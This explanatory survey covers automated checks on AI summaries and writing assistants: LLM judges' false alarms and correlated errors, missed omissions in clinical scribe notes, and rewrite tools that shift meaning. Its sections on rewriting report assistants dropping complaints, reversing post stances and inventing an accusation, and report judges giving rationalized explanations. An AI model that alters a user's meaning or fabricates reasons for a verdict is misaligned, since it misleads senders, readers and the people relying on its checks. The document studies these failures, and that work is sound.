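Specialized detectors also do much better on text like their training data. Huang and Lane measured how well a detector trained on the RAGTruth dataset located the wrong words in summaries. It scored 0.84 on RAGTruth's own summaries and 0.32 on FaithBench's. Another detector, trained on examples of which 96% contained hallucinations, flagged far too much when hallucinations were rare. None of these benchmarks cover private messages, so a vendor's accuracy figure may mean little for them.

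Across the six tasks in Huang and Lane's benchmark, GPT-5-mini completely missed a quarter of the passages that people had marked. Huang and Lane had GPT-5.4 sort these misses, and it attributed 64% to mistakes by the human annotators. Most of the rest were overgeneralizations, like those that Peters and Chin-Yee counted in science summaries, or small unsupported details. No person checked the sorting, so the shares are only approximate, but the pattern is plausible because a dropped qualification departs from the source only slightly, unlike a changed day, which contradicts it outright.

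### Why most warnings are false

Suppose a check does as well in daily use as FaithJudge did on FaithBench, flagging 84% of unfaithful summaries and passing 84% of good ones. If it runs on 1,000 summaries, of which 50 are unfaithful, it would catch 42 of the 50 and miss 8. It would also wrongly flag 152 of the 950 good summaries, so 42 of its 194 flags, or about 22%, would be correct.

In general, if a share p of summaries is unfaithful, d is the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is

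dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

On FaithBench, 92% of FaithJudge's flags were right, because about two thirds of the summaries in that comparison were unfaithful. If only 1% of summaries were unfaithful, just 5% of the hypothetical check's flags would be right. If 5% were unfaithful, the check would need to cut its false alarm rate from 16% to 4.4%, without lowering its detection rate, for half of its flags to be right.

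The effect of false alarms depends on what happens when the check flags a summary. If Ana's phone shows her the clinic's original message instead, the 152 false alarms add a little reading time. If it shows a warning each time, she will probably start ignoring the warnings. The eight missed errors are a problem either way, because she may trust a summary more after it passes a check.

The same arithmetic applies to published error rates. The hypothetical check flags 19% of summaries when only 5% are unfaithful, so a leaderboard that reported the flagged share would make the summarizer look almost four times as bad as it is. If m is the flagged share, the true error rate is (m − f) / (d − f), which here is 0.034 / 0.68, or 5%. But this correction requires d and f to have been measured on the same sort of text.

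### What a judge has to see

Giving the judge better material can reduce false alarms. Kumar and colleagues at the company Hosho varied what judges saw and kept the rest of the prompt the same. Without the source document, the three judges' balanced accuracy on the 1,100 claims was between 56.5% and 58.7%, barely better than guessing. The weakest judge with the source did far better than the strongest without it. This is unsurprising, since "The clinic moved the scan to Tuesday" looks fine to anyone who hasn't read the clinic's message, but it means that using a better judge doesn't make up for withholding the source.

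Giving a judge extra material can make it less accurate. Kumar and colleagues tested a judge on 632 sentences from news summaries. Without the article, it flagged 80% of the correct sentences. With the article, it flagged 31%. When they also added a good summary written by a person, the figure rose to 70%. They attribute the rise to good summaries selecting different facts. The judge apparently compared the sentence with the human summary, did not find it there and called it unsupported, although the article supported it. On questions with a single right answer, a reference answer helped. A messaging app that checks a new summary against both the thread and an earlier summary of it might run into the same problem.

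However, a judge can work almost as well with only part of the source. On longer question-answering material, a judge given only the three source sentences closest to each claim, which made up 11% of the text, found 91% of the errors, compared with 93% for a judge given everything. It also raised slightly more false alarms. Numbering the source sentences and requiring the judge to cite one for each error it reported reduced false alarms by about 14%.

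A judge that lacks key information can also make a system's answers worse if the system acts on its feedback. In a test of instruction following, models revised their answers after feedback from a judge that hadn't seen the instructions. The share of requirements they met fell from 84% to 70%. When the models were told to revise without any feedback, the share rose from 84% to 87%.

Kumar and colleagues wrote down their predictions before running the experiments, and only 32 of the 81 they tested met the standard they had set. For another 31, the effect was absent or the opposite of what they predicted. The theory behind the experiments therefore has weak support, but the measured differences don't depend on the theory. The result about human summaries comes from one dataset and one judge, though it was the same in repeated runs.

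A judge's verdicts also depend on what it is prompted to look for. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' verdicts with human labels of factual correctness for 900 answers. Judges told to look for anything the reference didn't support flagged many correct answers that only added a true detail. For most combinations of judge and answering model, a prompt about factual correctness brought the verdicts closer to the human labels. To check an intermediary, however, the judge needs to look for unsupported statements. If the intermediary silently corrects Ana's £400 to £450, a judge looking only for false statements will pass the change because £450 is correct.

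### Reasons made to fit the verdict

An LLM judge usually explains its verdict, but the explanation may not reflect what led to the verdict. An explained verdict can therefore seem easier to audit than a bare score when it isn't. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) uses the term "rationalization bias" for explanations that sound plausible but follow irrelevant cues instead of the text.

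In one experiment, five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters acted as judges on a purpose-built set of 1,000 summaries. In most of the tests, the judge chose between two paraphrases of the same content by the same model. The prompt labelled one as written by a language model and the other as written by older summarizing software. The experimenters first swapped the labels, then corrected them. The texts stayed the same, but with an ordinary prompt the judges changed their verdict in 76% to 85% of cases. Telling them to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency in turn made almost no difference.

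A stricter procedure worked much better. The judge first wrote notes with quotations from the texts, then had to score the summaries from those notes alone, without changing the notes, before giving a verdict. Under this procedure, judges changed 5% to 22% of their verdicts. Padding and a confident tone also influenced them less. Both had more influence on judges that worked through the list of criteria than on judges given the ordinary prompt.

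The size of the effect is uncertain. No condition in the experiment asked the judge again without revealing anything, so some of the changes may be a reaction to being asked a second time. The judges were small, the paper gives no confidence intervals, and choosing the better of two summaries is a different task from deciding whether one is faithful. Still, it is easy for a platform to remove any label showing which system wrote a summary and to require quotations before the verdict.

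Explanations can influence people too. Atasoy and colleagues asked two people to decide the cases where both of the study's judges disagreed with a dataset's human label. The two people sided with the judges in 71% of these cases on one dataset and 87% on the other. Many of the old labels may well have been wrong, as GPT-5.4's sorting also suggested. But the two people had co-written the study, and they had read the judges' reasons before deciding, whereas a fair test would have hidden those reasons.

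### When the judge makes the same mistake

Suppose the clinic had written that it was moving Wednesday's scan forward two days, meaning to Monday. A summarizer might say the scan is now on Friday, and a judge trained on similar text might misread the message the same way and approve the summary. The worry is that language models are too similar to check one another properly.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) gives good evidence for this outside summarization. In its tests, judges graded other models' answers to multiple-choice questions. They consistently overrated models weaker than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they would have given it too. Some judges especially overrated models from their own provider. The paper recommends using human-labelled data to measure a judge's errors separately for each model it grades.

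The evidence is more reassuring about whether models favour their own outputs when judging faithfulness. Tamber and colleagues had o3-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick judge their own and each other's outputs. o3-mini found more hallucinations in its own responses than in Gemini's, Gemini found slightly more in its own than in o3-mini's, and Llama ranked its own responses last. This rules out a large self-favouring bias in the rankings, but not mistakes that all three models share.

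One remedy is to take a majority vote among several judges. If three judges each caught 84% of unfaithful summaries, passed 84% of faithful ones and made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would raise both figures to 93%. In the example with 50 unfaithful summaries in 1,000, the share of flags that are correct would rise from 22% to 42%.

Actual judges are far from independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families entailment questions, the same kind of decision that a faithfulness check makes. Each question had labels from 100 people. The number of independent votes that k judges are worth is roughly

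k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

where r is the average correlation between their errors. On the main dataset r was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of that quality would almost never have agreed on a wrong answer. The panel roughly matched its best member on one dataset and did worse on the other two. (Two thirds of the questions were ones on which people themselves disagreed to a medium or high degree, which makes them harder than most summary sentences. And a platform can only tell which judge is best if it has human labels.)

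Better models still make many of the same mistakes as one another. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested judges on choosing the better of two responses. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92% of the time on average, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three together provide only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. All three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent, even though they came from different companies. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that language models share errors even with a different type of model built for grading.

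Hossain and colleagues found that judges' errors were more independent when a panel mixed strong models with small open ones, since the two groups tend to fail on different items. A panel of eleven was equivalent to 3.8 independent votes. On one dataset, the panel was slightly less accurate than the three strong judges alone (91.5% against 93.3%) because the small models were wrong so often. On a harder dataset, it was more accurate (71.3% against 68.0%).

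Having several judges vote brings small and uneven gains in checking faithfulness itself. In Tamber and colleagues' main test on FaithBench, o3-mini alone scored 84.0%, while a vote among four judges, including o3-mini, scored 80.2%. In four other comparisons, a vote among three judges beat the best single judge by about 3 points on news summaries, 1.5 points on FaithBench with the grey areas included, and less than a point on text written from data tables. It lost by 1.6 points on question answering. Tamber and colleagues kept a single judge for their leaderboard to save money.

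## Can a checker notice what a summary leaves out?

At the end of an appointment, Ana's doctor tells her: "Take one of these tablets each morning for the swelling in your knee. Have it with food. If your stools turn black, stop taking them and call us the same day." The clinic's AI system sends a summary to her phone: "Take one tablet each morning, with food, for the swelling in your knee." A checker that splits the summary into claims will find support for each one in what the doctor said and give the summary a perfect score. But the summary doesn't tell Ana to stop taking the tablets and call the clinic if her stools turn black, which can be a sign of internal bleeding.

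Such a checker measures precision, the share of the summary's claims that the source supports. To notice the missing warning, it has to measure recall, the share of the source's facts that the summary keeps. That means starting from the source and looking for each fact in the summary.

Simple recall, the share of the original facts that a summary keeps, doesn't help much, because every summary leaves things out. If the appointment contained 40 facts, a good summary might keep ten and score 25%, while a version that kept everything except the warning would score 97.5%. The checker has to judge which omissions matter, and that depends on the reader. Ana needs the warning, but a receptionist booking her next visit needs only the date.

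### How often AI clinical notes leave things out

The best evidence comes from medicine, where AI scribes listen to consultations and draft the doctor's notes. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had GPT-4 write 450 notes from transcripts of mock consultations, using various prompts. Two doctors compared each note with its transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. They found hallucinations in 1.47% of the notes' sentences, and 3.45% of the transcripts' sentences contained something clinically relevant that the note left out.

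The doctors graded an error as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. They graded 44% of the hallucinations as major, compared with 16.7% of the omissions. But omissions were so much more common that there were still 286 major omissions, about two for every three notes, and only 84 major hallucinations. In one series of experiments, better prompts cut the major omissions across 25 notes from 61 to none. The researchers were testing prompts for their own product, and the model dates from 2023.

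In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations, some recorded with actors as patients and others simulated or written for the study. Two AI models tried to refute each suspected error, and a third decided when they disagreed. Of the 565 notes, 31.3% had at least one error that survived this review, and 15.4% had an omission. In one consultation, the clinician asked about allergies and the patient answered, but the note recorded a prescription and left out the allergy status. One product repeatedly left out the diagnosis while keeping the advice that followed from it.

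Under the study's written rubric, 476 of the 617 graded errors were critical, meaning they would plausibly change clinical action or safety. A physician who co-wrote the study regraded 20 of the 617, agreeing on 16 and rating the other four as more serious. An independent clinician regraded another 12, agreeing on nine and differing by one grade on the other three.

Omissions made up 23.1% of the errors in this study, but 54% to 86% in earlier audits by human reviewers. Much of that difference could come from how strict the reviewers were. When Fox and colleagues replaced their strict review instruction with a lenient one, the share of suspected errors that one model confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Published hallucination rates also vary widely, from 1.47% to 61.6% according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of medical summaries.

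### Why judges miss omissions

In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, the same team (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) then tested whether LLM judges can find omissions. They needed notes with known gaps, but they couldn't treat clinicians' reference notes as complete, because all 98 that they audited differed materially from the transcripts. Instead, they had models list the facts in each transcript, repair the note to match, and remove one fact. Almost a third of the facts appeared more than once in a note, which made them harder to remove. The final test had 293 notes with an omission, 202 with an addition or alteration, and 112 intact notes.

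In a paired test, a judge rated a flawed note and its intact original separately. The researchers counted how often the flawed note got the lower rating, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 50%. Eight simple judge designs scored 79% to 94% on additions and alterations, but only 50% to 63% on omissions.

A deployed checker has no intact original for comparison, so its usefulness depends on how many flawed notes it flags and how many intact ones. Among the designs that rated each note from 0 to 10, the best flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions, barely more than the 6.5% of intact notes it flagged. Asking for a yes-or-no verdict on completeness as well as faithfulness raised detection to about 40%, but the judge then also flagged about a third of the intact notes.

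The researchers work at Composo, a company that builds evaluation tools, and they also tested three wordings of a judge it uses in production:

| Instruction about omissions | Notes with an omission flagged | Intact notes flagged | Paired test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions don't count as errors (original) | 16.4% | 12.1% | 51.8% |
| No instruction | 13.1% | 12.1% | 50.5% |
| Report clinically significant omissions | 25.6% | 12.1% | 55.6% |

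Deleting the instruction to ignore omissions didn't help. Explicitly asking the judge to look for omissions improved results, but it still missed three quarters of them. With the original instructions, the same judge scored 88.6% on additions and alterations in the paired test.

According to Fox and colleagues, omissions are harder for the judge to catch than false statements because an omission leaves no words in the summary to compare with the transcript. They cite an earlier benchmark, AbsenceBench, in which models found missing text much more easily when researchers marked where it had been removed. A checker can't add such markers because it doesn't know where the omissions are.

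These judges ran with reasoning turned off. More reasoning raised one judge's paired score on omissions from 57% to 67%. A better model reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Gemini 3.1 Pro, with an ordinary prompt and minimal reasoning, flagged 19.9% of notes with omissions and only 2.1% of intact ones, but its paired score was still much lower for omissions (68%) than for additions and alterations (96%).

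### Asking about one fact at a time

Detection improved when the researchers replaced the question "Is anything missing?" with a separate question about each fact. In their pipeline, a model without access to the note first lists the important facts in the transcript. A second step removes weak entries and grades the rest by severity. A model then checks whether the note contains each fact, about 38 per consultation. The pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

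This check caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission and 39.7% of those missing a critical fact, with a false alarm rate of 2.7%. It also identifies the missing fact, so a doctor can check that point without rereading the whole note. Averaging the answers into one score works much worse, because one missing fact in 38 hardly changes the average.

Most of the improvement came from having the judge give a separate verdict on each fact. When the researchers gave an ordinary judge the list but still asked for a single score, its paired result rose from 57% to 63%. With separate verdicts, the result was 79%.

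A single prompt caught more omissions. An automatic prompt optimizer wrote its instructions, which were to list the transcript's facts and check them one by one, but they worked well only when the model had enough space to reason. The prompt then caught 36.9% of the notes with an omission and 58.9% of those missing a critical fact, with 6.2% false alarms. It cost about 5 cents per note, versus 45 cents for the pipeline, but it gives only a score and doesn't name the missing fact.

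Listing facts first doesn't necessarily help a system write the note. When Asgari and colleagues had GPT-4 extract facts before writing, there were 47 major omissions across 25 notes, compared with 24 using a structured prompt. The pipeline scored only 66% on additions and alterations in the paired test, because an invented sentence doesn't remove any fact from the list. A platform that uses the pipeline also needs a faithfulness check.

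The researchers built the test by listing facts, so it may favor a checker that does the same. They counter that a separately written fact-by-fact method did about as well in the paired test. A physician also sided with the pipeline in all ten sampled cases where it and an ordinary judge disagreed, but that physician was the study's lead author.

The results on real scribe notes are more informative. The researchers ran both methods on 87 notes from the commercial scribes with a confirmed omission and 174 in which the earlier review had found no errors. The pipeline flagged 51.7% of the notes with omissions and 22.4% of the others, while the single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%. Some of the apparent false alarms may be real omissions that the review missed, but the original thresholds clearly didn't transfer well to these notes. With a stricter threshold, the single prompt flagged 32.2%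 of the notes with omissions and 5.2% of the others.

At those rates, if 154 of 1,000 notes had an omission, as in the scribe study, the prompt would catch about 50 of them, miss 104 and wrongly flag 44 other notes. The prompt might do worse on new notes, because the researchers chose the threshold using the same notes they tested it on.

### Learning which facts matter

Fact-by-fact checks depend on knowing which facts are important. In the judge study, two models grading importance without guidance agreed little more than they would by chance (a kappa of 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). With a written rubric, kappa was 0.66, though the models and facts also differed.

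Hospitals can also use decades of clinician-written summaries as a guide. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 3,500 hospital admissions to predict which sentences in a patient's records a clinician would include in a summary. An LLM judge then checks whether each new AI summary covers the 100 sentences the model ranks highest. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead uses LLM judges to assess both importance and coverage, and calibrates the thresholds for flagging an omission.

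Two board-certified clinicians reading the same records often disagreed about what a summary should have included. They reviewed 250 omissions that Lin and colleagues' system had flagged in 25 summaries. At least one clinician considered 141 of the omissions meaningful, but both agreed on only 71. When an LLM judged importance instead, the figures were 83 and 17.

The study didn't measure how many omissions the system missed, which would have required clinicians to read about 580 sentences per admission. If clinicians routinely leave out an important fact, the system will also learn to treat it as unimportant. Private messages have no comparable archive of summaries written by people who knew what the reader needed.

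### Changing the source to test the summary

A different approach is to alter a fact in the source and measure how well the summary still fits. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) gives the example of a meeting where someone says that nearly three quarters of primary schools are doing well. The method changes this to "two thirds" and leaves the summary alone. If the summary mentions "three quarters", a language model should assign the summary a lower probability after the change. If the summary leaves the figure out, its probability should change little.

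Let ℓ(S | X) be the average log-probability that a model gives each token of summary S after reading source X, and let X′ be the altered source. The method calculates

Δ = ℓ(S | X) − ℓ(S | X′)

A large positive Δ suggests that the summary includes the fact, and a Δ near zero suggests that the summary omits it. Averaging Δ over up to three different replacements makes the result less dependent on any one of them.

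The researchers tested this on 80 pairs of meeting summaries, each with one complete version and one lacking a particular detail. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen summary with an omission gets a higher omission score than a randomly chosen complete one. Guessing gives 0.5. With four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, the method scored 0.764 to 0.825. The best competing method, an entailment model that compared the fact with the summary, scored 0.640. Several of the other competing methods were the researchers' own adaptations of published methods, so the comparison doesn't show that the originals would do as badly.

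The signal depends on the right fact. When the researchers used replacements meant for other examples, AUROC fell to between 0.533 and 0.553. But deleting the fact worked about as well as replacing it, so finding a plausible alternative may not be worth the effort.

The method's main weakness is that it also reacts to wording. In one example, replacing "simple" with "straightforward" in the source made the method rank the two summaries in the wrong order. With one replacement per fact, its AUROC was 0.713 to 0.779. Subtracting the effect of paraphrases lowered that to between 0.591 and 0.624, slightly below the entailment model's score. The method also failed to distinguish "two years" from "several years" in one case.

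Many of the omissions in this test were small, such as "a large share" in place of "nearly three quarters", so the results may not apply to a summary that drops a whole warning. The method also needs access to the model's token probabilities, and somebody has to choose which fact to test. For example, someone would have to decide that the advice about black stools matters before the method could check whether Ana's summary includes it.

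### What the best checks still miss

In the test by Fox and colleagues, the single prompt missed 63% of the notes with an omission and 41% of those missing a critical fact. Even when the note contained no trace of the omitted fact, the prompt missed 47%.

The hardest cases were 57 notes in which the researchers removed the main statement of a fact but left another mention, usually under a different heading. For example, a penicillin allergy might be missing from the allergy list but appear in the account of an old illness, so a pharmacist who checks only the list would miss it. The pipeline caught none of these cases, and the single prompt caught four, about as many as its false alarm rate would produce by chance. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately, but they haven't tested this.

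Human reviewers miss many omissions too. In one study, physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught about a quarter to a third of the planted omissions. In another, clinicians who had the source beside them found 50.4% of the omissions.

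## Do writing assistants keep what the sender meant?

Ana's roof still leaks after the repair, so she drafts a message to the roofer: "I'm not happy with the repair. I might have to ask someone else to look at it." Her phone offers to improve the message and returns: "Thank you for your work on the roof! I'll be getting a second opinion on the repair." The new version omits her complaint and turns something she might do into something she will do. Ana reads it, finds it more polite than her own, and sends it.

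Ana is well placed to check the message because she knows what she meant and saw the delivered version before it went out, unlike someone whose message the receiver's phone summarizes. But people often approve text that differs from what they would have written.

### Measuring a change of meaning

The simplest measure is a stance label. A person or a language model labels the draft and the edited version as for, against or neutral, and if the labels differ, the meaning is counted as changed. Labels are easy to interpret, but they only work for topics that people can be for or against, and they miss changes that leave the text on the same side. A finer version scores stance from 0 to 1, so it can detect an edit that turns mild support into strong support.

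Comparing embeddings works on any topic, but the distance between the two texts' embeddings doesn't show what changed, and it reflects style as well as meaning. Replacing "I" and "my" with impersonal nouns moves the embedding even if every claim stays the same. Changing a single fact may hardly move it, as Adeola's near-copies showed.

Any editing changes a text somewhat, so researchers also look at how people revise the same draft to get a sense of how much change is normal. But people revising their own work can change their minds about what to say, which an assistant isn't free to do for them.

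Small words are a problem for all of these measures. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026), an audit of AI rewrites, gives the example of an editor changing "roughly 1.5 percent" water to "exactly 1.5 percent". If the true value is 1.49 percent, the edit has made a correct statement false. The change is easy to spot when the two versions are side by side, but harder if the AI also rewrites the surrounding sentences to match.

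### Essays that stop taking sides

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. The researchers randomly assigned 55 of them to a group that could use GPT-4o mini however they liked, and 45 to write without AI. Before analysing the essays, they classed 28 of the 55 as light users, who had generated less than 40% of their text with the model, and the other 27 as heavy users.

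GPT-4o then judged the stance of each essay. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people writing without AI. This is a relative increase, so if 30% of the essays written without AI were neutral, about 51% of the heavy users' essays would be.

Participants were randomly given access to AI, but they chose how much to use it, so this comparison isn't randomized. People with no strong view about money may be more likely both to have AI write the essay and to end up with a neutral one. Comparing all 55 people who had access with all 45 who didn't would avoid this problem, but the headline figure leaves out the light users, whose essays resembled those written without AI.

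The trial also didn't record what people thought about money before they wrote. In one published transcript, a heavy user asked for a list of ideas, then requested an introduction arguing that people need some money but that it can't bring true happiness alone. The researchers give the result as an example of a neutral essay. The model's list may have suggested that thesis, but the user asked for it, so the essay could be exactly what the user meant. Liu and colleagues avoided this uncertainty in their stance experiment by assigning the stance in advance.

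The heavy users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than people who wrote without AI rated theirs, but the two groups were about equally satisfied with their essays.

AI help doesn't always make writing more neutral. In a much larger experiment, reported in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 2,939 people wrote paragraphs of political opinion with and without AI. More than 11,000 readers, who didn't know which paragraphs were written with AI, found the writers more opinionated, competent and positive when they had used it. The tasks differ, since people writing a political opinion are expected to take a side, while a question about money and happiness lends itself to a balanced answer.

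Röttger and colleagues' findings on approval matter more for Ana. Writers objected to many of the distortions but still preferred the AI-assisted text, even when the researchers pointed the distortions out. The team also trained reward models, which score text so that developers can steer a language model towards higher-scoring output. This reduced the distortions writers objected to, but writers then accepted the text less often. A company that tunes its assistant to maximize acceptance could therefore make the distortions worse. The same preference is an obstacle for tools that ask senders to confirm what they meant.

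### When the request is only for grammar

Editing a finished draft should be safer than generating text. Abdulhai and colleagues tested this on 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Each student had revised their essay after an expert commented on it. The researchers gave the first drafts to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Claude Haiku model with five different instructions: revise generally, edit minimally, correct the grammar, complete the essay from its first paragraph, or expand it. In most of the analysis, the models also received the expert's comments.

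One student wrote that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars", because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Under the grammar instruction, Claude Haiku removed "perhaps", which turned a tentative conclusion into a definite one. It also reversed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which supports self-driving cars, but still used it as a reason against them. Finally, it added that America is not ready "until we can implement them efficiently". No grammatical error in the student's sentence required these changes.

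A stance label would miss all three changes, because both versions conclude that America isn't ready. An entailment model would have a good chance of catching the reversed reason. Judges tend to miss small overstatements like the one created by dropping "perhaps".

This example doesn't show how common such changes are. Abdulhai and colleagues mainly measured embedding distance. Without the expert's comments, grammar edits moved the essays little, by 0.010 to 0.013 on one embedding model's scale. With the comments, the shift was about three times as large for Gemini (0.033) and GPT-5 mini (0.042).

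Many of the expert's comments were about content, so a model given them along with a request to fix the grammar had conflicting instructions. In one essay, GPT-5 mini's grammar edit added a passage on what hackers could do to a car. The student's revision added one too, presumably because the expert had asked for it.

The "minimal" condition also allowed more than its name suggests, because its prompt told the model to "rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count". Measured with a second embedding model, these rewrites moved the essays by 0.24 for GPT-5 mini and 0.35 for Gemini, compared with 0.05 and 0.04 for grammar edits without comments. Much of the larger shift could be a change in style. When asked for a general revision, the models cut pronouns by 40% to 60% and used at least 57% more adjectives, while the students' own revisions changed most word classes by less than 5%.

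Reading the essays gives stronger evidence of changed meaning than the distances do. One student began with a crash on a slippery road that badly injured several of a roommate's friends. The student then listed things that can affect drivers, including tiredness and alcohol, but never said what caused this crash. GPT-5 mini's general revision attributed it partly to "impaired driving judgment" and a lapse of attention. The assignment called for a newspaper opinion piece, where this would be an invented accusation against real people.

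In the draft, the same student was wary of self-driving cars and would not buy one. The student then revised it to argue firmly that "we should not popularize self-driven cars". GPT-5 mini's version instead supported "continued development and careful integration", though the writer still would not buy one. Both revisions changed the draft's position, which the student was entitled to do but the model was not. The model's grammar edit kept the student's position and didn't invent a cause for the crash.

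All three models were small, cheap ones from 2025 or earlier, so we can't tell from these results how often today's best models make such changes.

Private messages also carry feelings and reasons, which an argument about cars doesn't test well. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) found that when language models rewrote personal narratives, they used fewer causal connectives, such as "because", and made the narrator sound more distant from the events. A reader may then learn what happened but not why the writer thinks it happened.

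*LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals* (2026) examines how polishing flattens signals such as anger and distress, including when the user asks the assistant to fix grammar or preserve tone. If polishing lowered everyone's anger by the same amount, a roofer who knew that Ana used an assistant could allow for it. To test whether readers could make this correction, the study retrained an emotion-rating model on polished messages. In the test with Llama 3.1 8B, an older small model, retraining recovered none of the lost accuracy for distress or emotional intensity. Polishing had apparently made messages with different levels of distress too similar to tell apart.

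### Posts that lean the same way

Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) found in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* that writing assistants' mistakes often lean in the same direction. Their effects on public debate therefore may not roughly cancel out, as the effects of random mistakes might. The researchers asked nine models to improve human-written tweets or turn short arguments into posts, on 13 contested topics in all, and instructed them to keep "the user's voice and meaning".

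The researchers scored each post's stance from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) by comparing its embedding with the average embeddings of texts that people had labelled for and against. Most models made posts more favourable to feminism, gun control, abortion rights and marijuana legalization, and less favourable to atheism and the death penalty. For example, Llama 3.1 8B turned a wry tweet about being called ugly for wanting a better world into a declaration of pride, which raised its feminism score from 0.70 to 0.97.

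The main analysis excludes posts that changed sides, on the assumption that users would reject them. The researchers report those separately. The table gives the share of posts that changed sides for a small open model and for a newer commercial one:

| Topic | Gemma 3 12B: against to for | Gemma 3 12B: for to against | GPT-5.6 Luna: against to for | GPT-5.6 Luna: for to against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
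| Feminism | 60.8% | 0.4% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Gun control | 31.6% | 0.2% | 20.8% | 0.6% |
| Abortion (tweets) | 16.6% | 1.7% | 5.6% | 0.9% |
| Death penalty | 0.3% | 21.8% | 1.6% | 11.2% |
| Atheism | 1.3% | 19.3% | 3.6% | 1.5% |
| Donald Trump | 7.7% | 7.9% | 3.6% | 2.7% |

The newer model reversed a post's stance less often on every topic here, and on atheism it leaned slightly the other way. But it still reversed the stance of about a fifth of the posts against feminism or gun control.

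Some of these reversals are obvious. Llama 3.1 8B rewrote a tweet tagged "#AbortionIsMurder" as one tagged "#ProChoice". A small Mistral model rewrote a sarcastic tweet about cracking ice, tagged "#climatechangehoax", as a sincere warning tagged "#ClimateAction".

Other reversals may be scoring errors. On the original tweets, the scoring method agreed with human labels 82% to 92% of the time, depending on the topic. Random errors would move posts in both directions, so they can't explain the gap between 60.8% and 0.4%. A systematic error might explain part of it. If the posts against feminism tend to be ruder, a rewrite that removes only the rudeness could score as more favourable to feminism. The researchers showed that the scores change as expected when they tell a model to hold conservative or liberal views, but they didn't have people rate the rewritten posts.

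Asking a model for its opinion is a poor way to predict how it will edit. Across models and topics, the stance a model expressed when asked directly correlated only moderately with the direction of its edits (r = 0.41). For example, the models' answers about atheism tended to be favourable, but most of the models edited posts against it.

### How a small lean could spread

Tsirtsis and colleagues then asked what would happen if many people on a social network used the same assistant. They adapted a standard model of opinion dynamics. At each step, a person's new opinion is

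λ × (their original opinion) + (1 − λ) × (the average opinion they see)

where λ measures stubbornness. With an assistant in between, people see edited opinions. In the simplest version, an opinion x comes out as mx + (1 − m)ν, which pulls it towards the assistant's neutral point ν. A smaller m means a stronger pull.

Suppose the average opinion is 0.45, the neutral point is 0.7 and m is 0.8. A single round of editing raises the average by 0.2 × (0.7 − 0.45) = 0.05. But people then adjust to the edited posts they read, and the assistant edits their next posts too. If everyone uses it and is equally stubborn, and influence in the network is balanced, the eventual shift is the one-off shift multiplied by

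(1 − λ) / (1 − m(1 − λ))

When λ is 0.3, this factor is about 1.6, and the average opinion ends up at 0.53 instead of 0.45. If opinions cluster near the average, a majority mildly against becomes a majority mildly in favour.

The researchers also ran simulations on a real Twitter network of about 81,000 users, estimating the assistant's bias from Gemma's actual edits. When 60% of users adopted the assistant, the average opinion on abortion shifted by up to 8.9 times the one-off bias across the settings they tried. The effect was weaker when people were more stubborn.

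The simulation assumes that adopters run every post through the same model and never reject an edit, and that readers take posts at face value. It also leaves out news, events and the platform's ranking of posts. In an extended version, people with stronger opinions used the assistant less, but opinion still moved in the direction of the assistant's bias. The simulations show that amplification is possible under these assumptions, but nobody has measured it on a real platform. LinkedIn, the researchers' main example of a platform with a tool for improving posts, discontinued the tool in 2026.

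### One line in Grok's instructions

A platform's own instructions to an AI can also introduce a slant. X's "Explain this post" feature uses the AI model Grok to give readers background on other people's posts. X publishes the prompt, so Tsirtsis and colleagues could recreate the feature. They ran their version five times on each of 78 posts about abortion, half pro-choice and half pro-life. This produced 1,170 statements, which GPT-5.4 classified by stance.

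For pro-choice posts, 35% of Grok's statements supported the post's position and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, more than half supported it and 4% opposed it. The researchers estimated the gap in support at 24 percentage points (95% credible interval 9 to 38), after accounting for repeated runs on the same post.

They then removed each of the prompt's four guidelines in turn. One was to provide "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary", while remaining objective. Including it widened the gap by 20 points (interval 11 to 28), and the gap that remained without it was not statistically significant. Because only the guideline changed, this is good evidence that it caused most of the lean. But the test covers only one topic, one version of Grok and posts from 2016, and no person checked GPT-5.4's classifications.

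Grok's explanation appears alongside the original post, so readers can still see what the sender wrote, but the roofer sees only the polished version of Ana's message. A platform could put a similar line into a writing assistant's hidden instructions, and neither Ana nor the roofer would know.

### What EU law requires

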